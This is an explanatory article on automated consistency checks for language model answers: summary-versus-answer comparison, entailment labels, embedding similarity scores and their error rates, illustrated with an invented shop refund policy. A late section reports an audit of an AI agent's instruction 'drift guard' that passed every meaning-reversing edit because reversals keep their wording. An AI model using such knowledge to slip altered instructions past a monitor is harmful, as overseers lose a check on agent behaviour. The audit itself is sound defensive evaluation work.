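# Consistency checking of language model responses: comparing summaries with full answers and testing outputs against stated constraints

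## What is compared with what, and what a mismatch shows

Consistency checking is a way to catch false statements by language models without a person looking up every fact. It automatically compares a model's output with something else and flags mismatches. One common check compares a model's full answer to a question with the model's own summary of that answer, usually by measuring how close the two texts are in meaning. Another uses a small program, called a checker, to test whether an answer meets each of its constraints, which are stated requirements such as a length limit or a fact the answer must include.

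Two texts are consistent if they don't contradict each other, whether or not what they say is true. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for long reports written by models, scores whether definitions, premises and figures stay compatible across a report, but does not test whether they are factually correct. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) treats a model's agreement with itself and its agreement with reality as separate requirements. It offers ways to repair the first, but no method that secures both.

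### A refund policy, misreported twice

An imaginary shop refunds only unopened items, and only within 14 days. A customer asks its chatbot about refunds and wants an answer of at most 50 words that mentions the time limit. Here are two answers the customer might get.

| | Full answer | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Case A | The shop refunds unopened items that you return within 14 days. It gives no refund on opened items. | You can get a refund on opened items within 14 days. |
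| Case B | The shop refunds unopened items that you return within 30 days. It gives no refund on opened items. | You can get a refund on unopened items within 30 days. |

Both answers meet the customer's constraints because each is 29 words long, including the summary, and mentions a time limit. But the summary is wrong in both cases, so a customer who reads only the summary is misinformed. The full answer is right in case A, while in case B it agrees with the summary and is also wrong.

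### Two meanings of "hallucination"

Most people would call the 30 days in case B a hallucination. The word can mean either a false statement by a model or a statement that isn't supported by the text the model should have relied on, whether or not it is true.

The older sense of "hallucination" concerns whether the source supports the output. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to machine translation, where researchers used the word for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarization then applied it to any part of a summary that the document did not support, whether or not it was true. As models grew more capable, the word came to cover factual errors as well.

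The same reply can be a hallucination in one of the two senses but not the other. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the prompt contains a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summarization might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who works on open-ended question answering might not, because it is true.

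Their remedy is to name the reference first. An evaluation has to fix a reference world W (a document, a database, the real world), the part of W that the model can see, and a policy P for cases where sources conflict. Those choices yield a truth function T, which labels each claim c in an output y as true, false or unknown, given the input x. Then:

y hallucinates if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in y.

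Comparing a summary with the full answer means using the full answer as W. The summary in case A then fails, and the summary in case B passes. If W is the shop's policy instead, both fail. A summary can therefore pass against the full answer and still fail against the policy, and discussions of "hallucination detection" often confuse the two checks.

Under this definition, a claim that W neither confirms nor refutes is unknown, which is not yet a hallucination. The older summarization usage would count it as a hallucination, so two studies could score the same summaries against the same documents and report different hallucination rates.

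### Where the pair comes from

A model may put the summary in the same response as the full answer, as a verdict at the top or a closing "in short". The model generates text in order, so whichever part comes second is conditioned on the first. *TVIR* (2026), which covers AI agents that write illustrated research reports, lists typical contradictions within a single report. The results may point to likely failure while the conclusion predicts near-certain success, or a report may label its findings as restricted and later present them as broadly applicable.

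A developer can instead ask for the summary afterwards, in a second request that contains the full answer. The full answer then serves as a source document, so research on summarization is relevant, although the source in those studies is usually text the model didn't write.

The developer can also ask for a short answer without showing the model its long one, in which case the short answer is not a summary. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) uses this method.

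Few studies directly test a summary against the same model's full answer. Most of the evidence comes from comparing answers with sources, repeated answers with each other, or short answers with long ones. A detection figure from one of these comparisons may not hold for another.

### What contradiction proves

Language researchers use three labels for the relation between two texts: entailment, contradiction and neutral. In *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022), a first statement entails a second if its truth makes the second true, and contradicts it if its truth makes the second false. The pair is neutral if the second could be either. Small changes in wording can change the label. If the first statement is "She didn't promise to help him," then "She promised to help him" contradicts it, but "She promised not to help him" is neutral. An entailment model is a classifier that assigns these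 labels. A language model judge, which is a language model prompted to decide whether a text meets some criterion, can also assign them.

Entailment can hold in only one direction. For example, "launched on 1 October 1998" entails "launched in 1998", but the reverse does not hold. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested whether repeated answers had the same meaning by requiring entailment in both directions, so their method put the full date and the year alone in different groups. A full answer should entail its summary, but the summary need not entail the full answer, because a summary is meant to drop detail.

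People disagree about these labels more than one might expect. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which five annotators labeled each of 225 sentence pairs, and all five agreed on only 105. Earlier annotators had marked every pair neutral, so these were borderline cases, and agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Still, annotators who disagreed about a pair tended to be fairly confident in their own labels.

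If two statements contradict each other, at least one is false. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*, used that fact to build a detection method that needs no outside source. A flagged contradiction does not show which statement is false. In case A, it is the summary. If the full answer had offered 30 days and the summary 14, the same contradiction would be flagged, but the summary would be correct.

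Both statements can also be false, as when one gives 30 days, the other gives 60, and the correct figure is neither. Mündler and colleagues had ChatGPT, as of 2023, write a second version of a sentence in a description. For the computer scientist William T. Freeman, for instance, the two versions gave different birth years, 1955 and 1960. When the two versions contradicted each other, annotators found both false 63.1% of the time. The model is obsolete and the pairs were not summaries, so this rate can't be assumed to hold for summaries by current models. The result is still evidence against repairing a mismatch by trusting the full answer and rewriting the summary to match.

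The guarantee also depends on the contradiction being real. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) sets strict criteria: the two claims concern the same object under the same conditions, time and measure, they cannot both be true, and the response neither withdraws one nor offers it as an alternative. An answer that first calls an artifact a bronze *zun* and ends by calling it a "bronze *ding*" meets these criteria. Case A also meets them, but it might not have if its summary had promised refunds on *faulty* opened items, because the full answer might simply have given the general rule and left out an exception.

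### What agreement proves

Agreement proves much less than a mismatch does. When the full answer entails the summary, the summary is true if the full answer is true, but may be true or false if the full answer is false. In case B, the false full answer entails its false summary, but it also entails "the shop refunds some items", which is true.

Agreement can still be evidence, to the extent that true answers produce it more often than false ones do. In odds form:

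odds of truth after a pass = odds before × P(pass | answer true) / P(pass | answer false).

How much a pass shows depends on how the pair was produced. A model that writes a summary from its full answer will carry over 30 days about as readily as 14, so the two probabilities are nearly equal and a pass barely changes the odds. A short answer produced independently may differ from the full answer when the model is guessing, but how often it does has to be measured.

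### What a summary leaves out

Suppose the summary in case A had been "You can get a refund within 14 days." This would not contradict anything in the full answer, but a customer with an opened box would still think they could get a refund. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous* (2025) calls this decontextualization, where a summary sentence takes information from the source but changes its meaning by removing crucial context.

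Language models often overgeneralize when they summarize, or did until recently. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B drew broader conclusions than the original in 26–73% of cases, while Claude models did so least. Summaries often turned a result about a study's participants into a statement about people in general. Asking for accuracy did not fix the problem. On medical abstracts, DeepSeek's rate was 26% under a plain prompt and 67% under one that warned against inaccuracies. The researchers also counted a shift from past to present tense as a broader conclusion, which is a minor change, so the upper figures probably overstate how many readers would be misled. The study compared summaries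 with texts the models had not written, and it used models from early 2025 or earlier.

### Whether a broken constraint is a hallucination

Suppose the chatbot states the refund policy correctly but takes 60 words over it. Researchers disagree about whether that is a hallucination.

*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) counts the 60-word answer as a hallucination, even though it contains no false statement. The paper's taxonomy, built to train detection models, has 11 types on three levels. The top level separates faithfulness (whether the output fits the instructions, the input and itself) from factuality (whether it fits the world). One type of faithfulness error, task requirement inconsistency, covers output that misses a required format, length, subject or tone. The annotation rules add that such output should otherwise agree with the input and with general world knowledge.

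The taxonomy also covers the two refund cases. Case B's wrong number is a factual recall error, provided the chatbot had no copy of the policy in its prompt. Case A is a contradiction within the output if the summary is part of the same response, and a contradiction with the input if the model wrote the summary afterwards from the full answer. The largest detection model that Xu and colleagues trained often confused these two types, which is understandable. It correctly labelled 71% of contradictions within the output, 44% of unmet task requirements and 32% of factual recall errors. This ordering makes sense because a contradiction is visible in the text, while recognizing a wrong fact takes knowledge that a small model may lack.

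Two surveys use "hallucination" in the broad sense. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give the example of a user who asks for one sentence and gets a paragraph. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, define a hallucination as any response outside the set of acceptable ones, which includes responses that ignore instructions. Liu and colleagues instead treat a failure to follow instructions as a separate kind of error, since the response may still be factually correct. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, uses the word only for unsupported real-world facts and calls other incorrect output an error, although it also labels a misread question a faithfulness hallucination.

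The narrow usage seems better for judging truth, because breaking a length limit doesn't make an answer false. A developer who includes length violations in a "hallucination rate" could lower it just by making answers shorter. Constraints on content, however, can bear on truth. If an answer must agree with the shop's written rules, one that breaks this constraint may well contain a false statement.

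### Error rates and similarity scores

The detection rate of a check is the share of bad answers that it flags; some papers call it recall or coverage. The false alarm rate is the share of good answers that it flags. Neither means much alone, since a check that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. "Bad" also needs a definition each time. If it means "the summary contradicts the full answer", case B counts as a good answer.

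Many checks output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which an answer is flagged. AUROC evaluates the score without a threshold. It is the probability that the score ranks a random bad answer as more suspect than a random good one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Farquhar and colleagues scored questions by how much the meaning varied across ten repeated answers, and reached an average AUROC of 0.790 for predicting wrong answers. They note that the method is not suited to errors a model makes consistently.

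Omissions are harder to score because the missing condition leaves no text to inspect. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested methods on 80 pairs of summaries, in which one summary included a given fact from the source and the other left it out. The best method that used only the text, an entailment model, scored 0.640, while an embedding-based method scored 0.501, about chance level. The paper's own method alters the fact in the source and measures how much less probable the summary becomes. It scored 0.764–0.825, but a simpler version that uses one altered source per fact fell to 0.591–0.624 after a correction for changes in wording alone. The method also requires someone to choose the fact to test beforehand.

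An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, made so that texts on similar matters lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) made this comparison practical for sentences by computing one embedding per sentence. Earlier networks had to process every pair of sentences together, so finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took about 65 hours, compared with about 5 seconds using embeddings. Unlike entailment, cosine similarity is symmetric, so swapping the summary and the full answer doesn't change the score.

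## Scoring a summary against the full answer with embedding similarity

To check a summary with embeddings, a program flags it if its cosine similarity to the full answer is too low.

### The steps

1. **Split.** The program cuts both texts into sentences, or leaves them whole.
2. **Embed.** It runs every piece through the same embedding model, because numbers from different models aren't comparable.
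3. **Compare.** It computes the cosine similarity between pieces of the summary and pieces of the full answer.
4. **Pool.** If this gives several scores, it combines them into one, for example by taking their mean.
5. **Decide.** It flags the summary if the pooled score is below a threshold.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show how the cosine formula works. Suppose a sentence of the full answer has the embedding u = (2, 1, 2) and a summary sentence has v = (2, 2, 1). Multiplying the matching numbers gives 4, 2 and 2, which add up to 8. The squares of each vector's numbers add up to 9, so each vector has length √9 = 3, and the similarity is 8 / (3 × 3) ≈ 0.89. An unrelated sentence with the embedding (1, 2, −2) would score (2 + 2 − 4) / 9 = 0 against u. Doubling every number in v would not change its similarity to u, because the cosine depends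 only on the vectors' directions.

The choice of cosine similarity seems to matter little. Reimers and Gurevych also tried Manhattan and Euclidean distance and got roughly the same results. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found thresholds ranging from 0.30 to 0.95 in shipped code.

Sentences lose their context when an answer is split. The second sentence of the shop's full answer, "It gives no refund on opened items", doesn't mention the shop by itself. A developer can add the customer's question to the start of every piece before embedding it, but the shared wording probably raises every score.

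### Whole texts or single sentences

The simplest version compares one embedding of the summary with one embedding of the full answer. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) applies this version to a source and a response as a low-compute baseline for its own method, and describes what the baseline measures as "coarse" distance. One wrong sentence in a long summary may barely change the embedding of the whole summary. The full answer also covers more material than its summary, so the two embeddings will differ somewhat even when the summary is perfect.

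The alternative is to match sentences. Ye, Simpson and Santos Rodriguez (2024), in *Using Similarity to Evaluate Factual Consistency in Summaries*, proposed a score called SBERTScore for comparing summaries with source documents. For summary sentences s₁ … sₘ and source sentences f₁ … fₙ, it is:

score = (1/m) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(sⱼ, fᵢ)

SBERTScore scores each summary sentence by its embedding similarity to the closest source sentence, then averages these scores. It beat BERTScore, an older metric that matches individual words by their embeddings, and was competitive with methods based on entailment or question answering. It was particularly good at identifying correct summaries, which is less useful here than catching bad ones.

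A summary sentence only needs support from one part of the source, so it makes sense to compare it with the closest source sentence. *FEQA* (2020) tried both the maximum and the average BERTScore over source sentences, and the maximum worked better. There is less evidence for comparing whole sentences instead of words. *DocAsRef* (2022) tried several sentence-level versions of BERTScore, and they improved results only for consistency, though that is the aspect that matters for this check.

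Sentence matching has trouble when a summary sentence merges two distant parts of the full answer, because no single sentence in the answer resembles it closely. *LongDocFACTScore* (2023) finds the three source sentences closest to each summary sentence, adds the sentences around them, and scores the result with another metric. *SIFiD* (2024) also uses cosine similarity to rate how relevant a document sentence is to a summary sentence. Embeddings seem better suited to finding relevant passages than to judging consistency, because finding a passage on refunds, for example, only requires recognizing the topic.

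### Mean or minimum

With sentence matching, the program still has to combine several scores into one. The numbers below are invented for illustration and assume a threshold of 0.80.

| Summary | Best-match scores | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five good sentences | 0.95, 0.93, 0.94, 0.92, 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Four good sentences, one bad | 0.95, 0.93, 0.94, 0.92, 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Nine good sentences, one bad | 0.93 nine times, 0.46 once | 0.88 | 0.46 |

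The mean passes all three summaries. It also detects bad sentences less reliably as summaries get longer, because each extra good sentence reduces the bad one's effect on the score. The minimum flags both summaries that contain a bad sentence, and it shows a reviewer which sentence to read.

But the minimum causes more false alarms. Suppose a good sentence has a 2% chance of scoring below the threshold, perhaps because it merges two points or just says "Check before you buy". If the sentences are independent, a good summary has about a 10% chance of a false alarm if it has five sentences, and about 33% if it has twenty. The minimum still seems the better default when the aim is to catch a single false statement, but it needs a lower threshold than the mean.

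Pooling doesn't help when the underlying similarity scores carry no useful signal. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) tested maximum, mean and softmax-weighted cosine similarity on 5,000 test items. All three had an AUROC of about 0.41 for detecting hallucinations, which is worse than chance.

### From the summary to the full answer

Sentence matching can give different scores depending on its direction, even though cosine similarity is symmetric. Suppose a full answer has five sentences and a one-sentence summary copies the first of them exactly. Matching the summary sentence to its closest sentence in the full answer gives a score of 1. If each sentence in the full answer is matched to the summary instead, the first scores 1 and the other four might score 0.40 each, for a mean of 0.52, so the summary would fail just for leaving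 things out.

Some evidence suggests that omission alone reveals little about errors. In *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The team had a second model condense the reasoning and measured the share of names and other entities it dropped. On one set of questions, that share predicted wrong final answers with an AUROC of only 0.51–0.57. The study tested whether answers were true, so it is only indirect evidence about summaries.

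Some omissions do mislead, such as leaving opened boxes out of the summary about refunds within 14 days. Checking the summary's sentences against the full answer will miss this. Checking the full answer's sentences against the summary wouldn't help much, because a low score doesn't distinguish a missing vital condition from a missing unnecessary detail.

### Comparing repeated whole answers

Two published methods use the same arithmetic to compare several answers to the same question, rather than a summary and a full answer. The theory is that a model that is guessing will give varying answers.

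Besta, Paleari and colleagues (2024), in *CHECKEMBED*, ask a model the same question several times without showing it its earlier replies. They embed each answer as a whole and compute the cosine similarity of every pair. If the mean similarity is above 0.9 and the standard deviation is below 0.05, they consider the answer very likely to be good. These thresholds are rough. Their own example of a confident model has a mean of 0.95 but a standard deviation of 0.06, slightly above the limit.

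The test of CheckEmbed used 238 model-written biographies in which people had marked each sentence as accurate, slightly inaccurate or very inaccurate. The rank correlation between CheckEmbed's scores and these marks was 0.73–0.76, depending on the embedding model. SelfCheckGPT, an earlier check that also uses repeated answers, reached 0.74 with an entailment model, but CheckEmbed was more than 30 times faster.

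Another of their experiments comes closer to checking a summary. GPT-4o summarized legal articles, once without errors and then with one to ten deliberate factual mistakes. Low scores became clearly more common only beyond five mistakes. On scientific descriptions, one mistake was enough to separate the scores. The legal result is discouraging for catching one wrong number in a summary, and the difference between legal and scientific text suggests that developers should test the method on their own kind of text first.

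Later researchers don't seem to have tested CheckEmbed by name, but Wang and colleagues tested a similar method that also averages the similarity of every pair of answers. Across six reasoning models and four sets of questions, it predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.67–0.88. *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)* (2026) compared embedding methods with entailment-based ones on six models and five sets of questions, and found that switching to embeddings did not make detection worse. EGKE worked best with a similarity function so steep that only nearly identical answers counted as alike.

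### Clustering repeated answers

Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues (2025), in *SINdex*, also start from repeated answers, but they sort them into groups before scoring. The model answers a question ten times. The program puts the question in front of each answer, embeds the result, and merges answers into clusters when their average cosine similarity is at least 0.95. It then computes:

SINdex = −Σᵢ p′ᵢ log p′ᵢ, where p′ᵢ = pᵢ × (average cosine similarity within cluster i)

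Here pᵢ is the share of answers in cluster i. If all ten answers are identical, there is one cluster and the index is 0. If seven fall in one cluster with an average similarity of 0.98 and three in another with 0.96, the adjusted shares are 0.686 and 0.288, and the index is 0.62 using natural logarithms. A higher index means the answers agree less, which gives more reason to suspect a hallucination.

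The adjustment for similarity within clusters doesn't always raise the index when a cluster is loose, although the paper states that it does. If a cluster's share of the answers is below about 0.37, multiplying that share by a number slightly under 1 makes the cluster's term in the index smaller. For example, five clusters of two answers each, with an average similarity of 0.96, give an index of 1.58 with the adjustment and 1.61 without it. The effect is small because answers are only grouped into a cluster if they are very similar.

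Clustering by embedding can handle some wording that entailment models misjudge. Asked for the third planet from the sun, a model might answer "The answer is Saturn" or "It is not Earth, it's Saturn". Abdaljalil and colleagues' program grouped these answers together, while a method that required entailment in both directions separated them.

SINdex got AUROCs of 0.76–0.94 in tests on four small models from 2023, with 400 questions from each of four datasets. It beat Farquhar and colleagues' method, semantic entropy, by up to 9.3%. But these figures are hard to trust, because the same embedding model that clustered the answers was also used to grade them. An answer counted as accurate if its cosine similarity to the reference answer was above 0.95. A wrong answer with an embedding that close to the reference would count as correct, and a correct answer in unusual words could count as a hallucination.

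Wang and colleagues provide a better test because they used a language model judge to compare answers with the references. They took five extra answers instead of ten and lowered the clustering threshold to 0.9 because the outputs were longer. SINdex scored 0.65–0.89 on the six reasoning models, about the same as averaging the similarities, so the clustering seems to add little. SINdex did better than averaging in 14 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, worse in 9, and the same in one.

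None of these AUROCs applies to a summary check, because a summary is not a separate attempt at the question.

### Matching names and numbers

A program can also check whether the names and numbers in a summary appear in the longer text, without using sentence embeddings. Deroy, Ghosh and Ghosh (2024), in *Applicability of Large Language Models and Generative Models*, did this for summaries of UK and Indian supreme court judgments. They measured the share of names in the summary that also appear in the judgment, and did the same for numbers. Both measures cover only what the summary includes, so omissions don't count against it.

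About 93–96% of the names and 96–98% of the numbers in GPT-4 Turbo's summaries of UK judgments also appeared in the judgments, depending on the prompt. LegLED, a summarizer trained on US legal documents, did much worse on Indian judgments, with 72% of names and 82% of numbers. It tended to insert American courts and statutes into summaries of Indian and British cases, an error that name matching is well suited to catch.

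A program that compares only the numbers in the two texts is less suited to catching a number that appears in the full answer but is misused in the summary. One summary had an agency trying to recover £4.5m. The judgment mentioned US$2.5m and, separately, a "Clause 4.5" in a settlement deed, and the researchers think the model confused the two. The program would find 4.5 in both texts and miss the error. It would also raise a false alarm if the full answer had "14 days" and the summary had "two weeks".

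A summary can also score higher by including fewer names. When Deroy and colleagues told ChatGPT to avoid hallucinations, a larger share of the names and numbers in its summaries matched the Indian court judgments, but the average number of names per summary fell from 16.5 to 13.9. The summaries also matched those written by legal experts less closely on most measures.

The researchers then tried an automatic repair that uses embeddings. The program replaces each unmatched name or number with the one from the judgment whose embedding is closest. This corrected a payment of 26,500 rupees to 29,500 and replaced an invented judge with the real one. Every replacement comes from the judgment, so the share of matches is bound to rise, and the rise doesn't show that the summaries are more accurate. The repaired summaries also did better on an entailment-based metric and mostly came closer to the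 expert summaries, which is better evidence. Still, the closest embedding may belong to the wrong number, and a wrong figure taken from the judgment is harder to catch than one that clearly doesn't belong. The researchers recommend that a person check the summaries.

Checking that each number in a chatbot's summary also appears in the full answer is a useful addition to cosine similarity. If two sentences are almost identical except that the full answer gives 14 days and the summary gives 30, their cosine similarity may be high, but the check will find no match for 30.

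### Where the method works

Embedding checks add little time. In a timing test by Wang and colleagues, a model took about 31 seconds to answer a question and 43 seconds to produce the extra answers that SINdex compares as well, while computing SINdex added 0.02 seconds. Checking a summary needs no repeated answers, so if the response already includes the summary, the embedding is the only extra computation.

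Embedding methods also work on models that a developer can reach only through an API. Wang and colleagues could not run three competing methods on DeepSeek-R1 because its API did not supply the probabilities of the output words, but the embedding methods needed only the text. Access to a model's internals can help a lot, though. In the 2026 study where cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.41, a classifier that used the model's internal activations reached 0.86.

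These scores are best at catching changes of subject. If a customer asks about refunds and the summary ends with "You can track your parcel online", that sentence has no close match in the full answer, so the minimum score will be low. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) tested a related comparison by counting how often a correct answer was closer to the question than a false one, with chance at 50%. The rate was 88–97% on HaluEval, a benchmark with hallucinations written by a language model, where false answers were often far from the correct ones. It fell to 69–78% on falsehoods written by people, which stayed close to the correct answers.

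Even the higher figure overstates what a deployed check can do, because the test compared a true answer with a false one, while a deployed check has to classify a single summary on its own. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested embeddings on that harder task. They produced no false alarms on artificial hallucinations, but catching real ones meant also flagging 100% of the good answers in HaluEval and 88% in RAGTruth, a set of answers that models wrote from supplied documents.

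Embedding checks may also do worse on specialized text and in languages with little training data, as Alansari and Luqman point out.

A weak score that takes little compute can still be useful when combined with another metric. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, scored pairs of summaries with SBERTScore and an entailment metric, and kept only the pairs in which the same summary scored higher on both metrics. Training on these pairs made several models' summaries more faithful to their sources.

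### Why case A should score high

In case A, the summary lists opened items as refundable, but the full answer rules this out. The summary shares the refund, the items and the time limit with the first sentence of the full answer, and "refund on opened items" with the second, so its embedding should be close to both. Because the summary has only one sentence, its minimum and mean scores are the same. Comparing numbers doesn't catch the error either, because 14 appears in both texts.

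Reimers and Gurevych evaluated embedding models by comparing cosine similarities with human ratings, from 0 to 5, of how related two sentences are. A promise of refunds and a refusal of them are closely related, so this kind of evaluation gives another reason to expect a high score.

Some evidence favors embedding similarity. Besta and colleagues collected pairs of passages that looked alike but had very different meanings, and pairs that looked different but meant much the same. CheckEmbed's scores for the two groups barely overlapped. But the summary in case A keeps most of the full answer's meaning and reverses only one condition, so the reversal is probably harder to detect.

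Similarity scores do less well on small changes that reverse a sentence's meaning. *FactSim* (2026) gives a toy example of four sentences that form two pairs with similar information. BERTScore scored the wrong pairs higher, which *FactSim* attributes to negation and sentence structure. When Frias changed an instruction to withhold a study drug into one to administer it, the cosine similarity was 0.96, high enough to pass even a threshold of 0.95.

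## Why high similarity can hide a contradiction

The two instructions about the study drug scored 0.96 because they share nearly all their words. People usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two, but they replace most of the words when they paraphrase it. A score based on wording will therefore often rate the reversal as more similar to the original than the paraphrase is.

Adding "never" to the sentence "The shop refunds opened items" reverses its meaning but keeps all five words. "Customers can get their money back after unsealing a product" means much the same as the original sentence but shares no words with it. The Jaccard index measures this overlap by dividing the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. It is 5/6 ≈ 0.83 for the reversal and 0 for the restatement. In the texts that Frias used, the index averaged about 0.72 for natural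 reversals and 0.06 for full restatements.

The training of embedding models helps explain why the scores follow wording. Training moves the embeddings of related texts closer together, and a sentence and its negation are closely related. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, gives the example of a question about the capital of Australia. "Sydney" and "Canberra" fit the question equally well, so their embeddings should be close together, although only "Canberra" is correct. Marín calls this a working hypothesis and has no general proof of it.

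*Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) notes that a common scale for human similarity ratings gives higher scores for shared topics and details but doesn't mention negation.

### A guard that missed every harmful edit

In August 2026, Frias audited a "drift guard" from a working AI agent system. The guard is supposed to flag rewritten instructions that change the original's meaning. It flags a rewrite if its cosine similarity to the original falls below 0.60.

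Frias tested the guard on 56 edits that broke the meaning of an instruction, and it flagged none of them. Their similarity scores ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997, so none came near the threshold. The guard also flagged none of 15 faithful rewrites, which scored from 0.869 to 0.993.

A higher threshold would not have fixed the problem. Even when Frias chose the threshold on the test data, balanced accuracy stayed below 0.58. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of good texts that pass, so random flagging scores 0.5.

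The audit used two sets of edits, and a separate authoring session wrote the second one. Results varied by the kind of edit:

| Edit | AUROC, first set | AUROC, second set |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Quantity or unit changed | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Constraint deleted | 0.480 | 0.467 |

An AUROC of 0 means that every harmful edit scored closer to the original than every faithful rewrite did. Changed quantities hurt detection far more than negation did, even though negation is the most notorious of these edits. This strengthens the case for comparing numbers separately.

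Frias also tested components of popular developer frameworks at their default settings. LlamaIndex has an evaluator that counts an answer as correct if its similarity to a reference answer is at least 0.8. The evaluator accepted 42.5–85% of the wrong answers, depending on the embedding model. A LangChain filter that removes redundant documents dropped 20–90% of the documents that disagreed with the one it kept. Frias read four of the frameworks' test suites and found no test with two texts that shared their wording but differed in meaning.

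### Separating wording from meaning

An AUROC near 0 is worse than chance, but Frias argues that it partly reflects how people write test examples. If every contradiction in a test set is a small edit and every faithful version is a full rewrite, the test can't show whether a model responds to meaning or to wording.

The remedy was a two-by-two design. Each original sentence gets four variants, which cover every combination of same or opposite meaning and close or distant wording. Here is an invented set for the sentence "It gives no refund on opened items":

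| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | The shop gives no refund on opened items. | Once you break the seal, you can't have your money back. |
| Opposite meaning | It gives a refund on opened items. | Even if you break the seal, you can have your money back. |

Frias tested nine embedding configurations on two tasks, which gave 18 results. One task was to tell whether two hypotheses differ, and the other was to tell whether a rewrite preserves a constraint. Each task used ten original sentences, and the two tasks together had 80 pairs.

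A careless test, which compares the bottom left cell of the table with the top right one, gave an AUROC of exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 results and at most 0.04 in the others. Comparing only within a column holds wording fixed, and AUROC then ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. The configuration in the audited guard scored 0.535 and 0.440, about chance. As a control, Frias confirmed that every configuration separated close from distant wording, with an AUROC of at least 0.975.

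The best embedding models did respond to reversals. When reversals and paraphrases both had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, the two strongest models separated them with an AUROC of 0.79–0.90. With overlap held constant, a reversal moved the embedding further than a restatement did in 29 of 36 comparisons. Without that control, the restatement moved it further in all 180. Frias briefly treated the result from the 180 comparisons as a main finding about embeddings, then dropped the claim because they did not control for word overlap, as the design was meant to do.

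Which of these figures applies depends on how the model writes the summary. If it copies phrases from the full answer, good summaries will also be close to the answer in wording, and the matched figures are the better guide. If it paraphrases freely, good summaries will score lower, and a copy that reverses the answer's meaning may score higher than any of them. Real summaries probably mix copying and paraphrase.

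That mixture is a problem even for a strong embedding model, because the check has only one threshold. The best thresholds for close and distant wording differed by 0.11–0.56, with a median of 0.26. At five thresholds that Frias found in shipped code or vendors' advice, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.450 to 0.700 across all configurations and tasks, with a median of 0.525.

### Repairs that failed on new texts

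Frias then tested the repairs a developer would probably try first, using the two sets of edits from the audit. Replacing the guard's embedding model with one of the strongest in the two-by-two test gave 0.485 on the first set and 0.433 on the second, where 0.5 is chance. Another repair, which Frias had predicted in writing would pass, fed both the cosine similarity and the word overlap into a small statistical model to correct for wording. It scored 0.750 on the first set but only 0.533 on the second.

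The correction failed because the relationship between wording and meaning differed between the two sets. Faithful rewrites had a word overlap with the original of 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set and 0.06 to 0.79 in the second. A team that tested the correction only on the first set would have released a check that performed close to chance on the second. An entailment model used in its place did no better, with an AUROC of 0.831 on the first set and 0.533 on the second.

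The tests are small, with ten pairs per task in each cell of the two-by-two design, so the uncertainty range of most individual results includes chance. One language model under one operator wrote the pairs, as short instructions about software or clinical work, and one annotator labeled them. The second set of edits came from a separate session, but not from an independent person. The 0 of 56 result is strong evidence about that guard at that threshold. The ranking of embedding models is much less certain, and a developer would need to repeat the test on their own texts.

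### Larger tests of negation

Tests with far more sentences gave similar results. Cao took sentence pairs with human similarity ratings and used a program to negate the first sentence of each. One pair was "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people rated 0.96 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight of nine embedding models scored the negated sentence as closer to the original than the paraphrase was. One of those eight gave the negation 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82. The ninth gave both 0.95.

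That example is worse than average. Among pairs with a human rating of 0.8–1, the paraphrase scored closer than the negation about 77% of the time, where chance is 50%. Among pairs rated 0.6–0.8, the negation scored closer in about 52% of cases. Pairs in that range are roughly equivalent, but some details differ or are missing. Summary sentences often relate to the full answer in this way, so the lower range may be more relevant.

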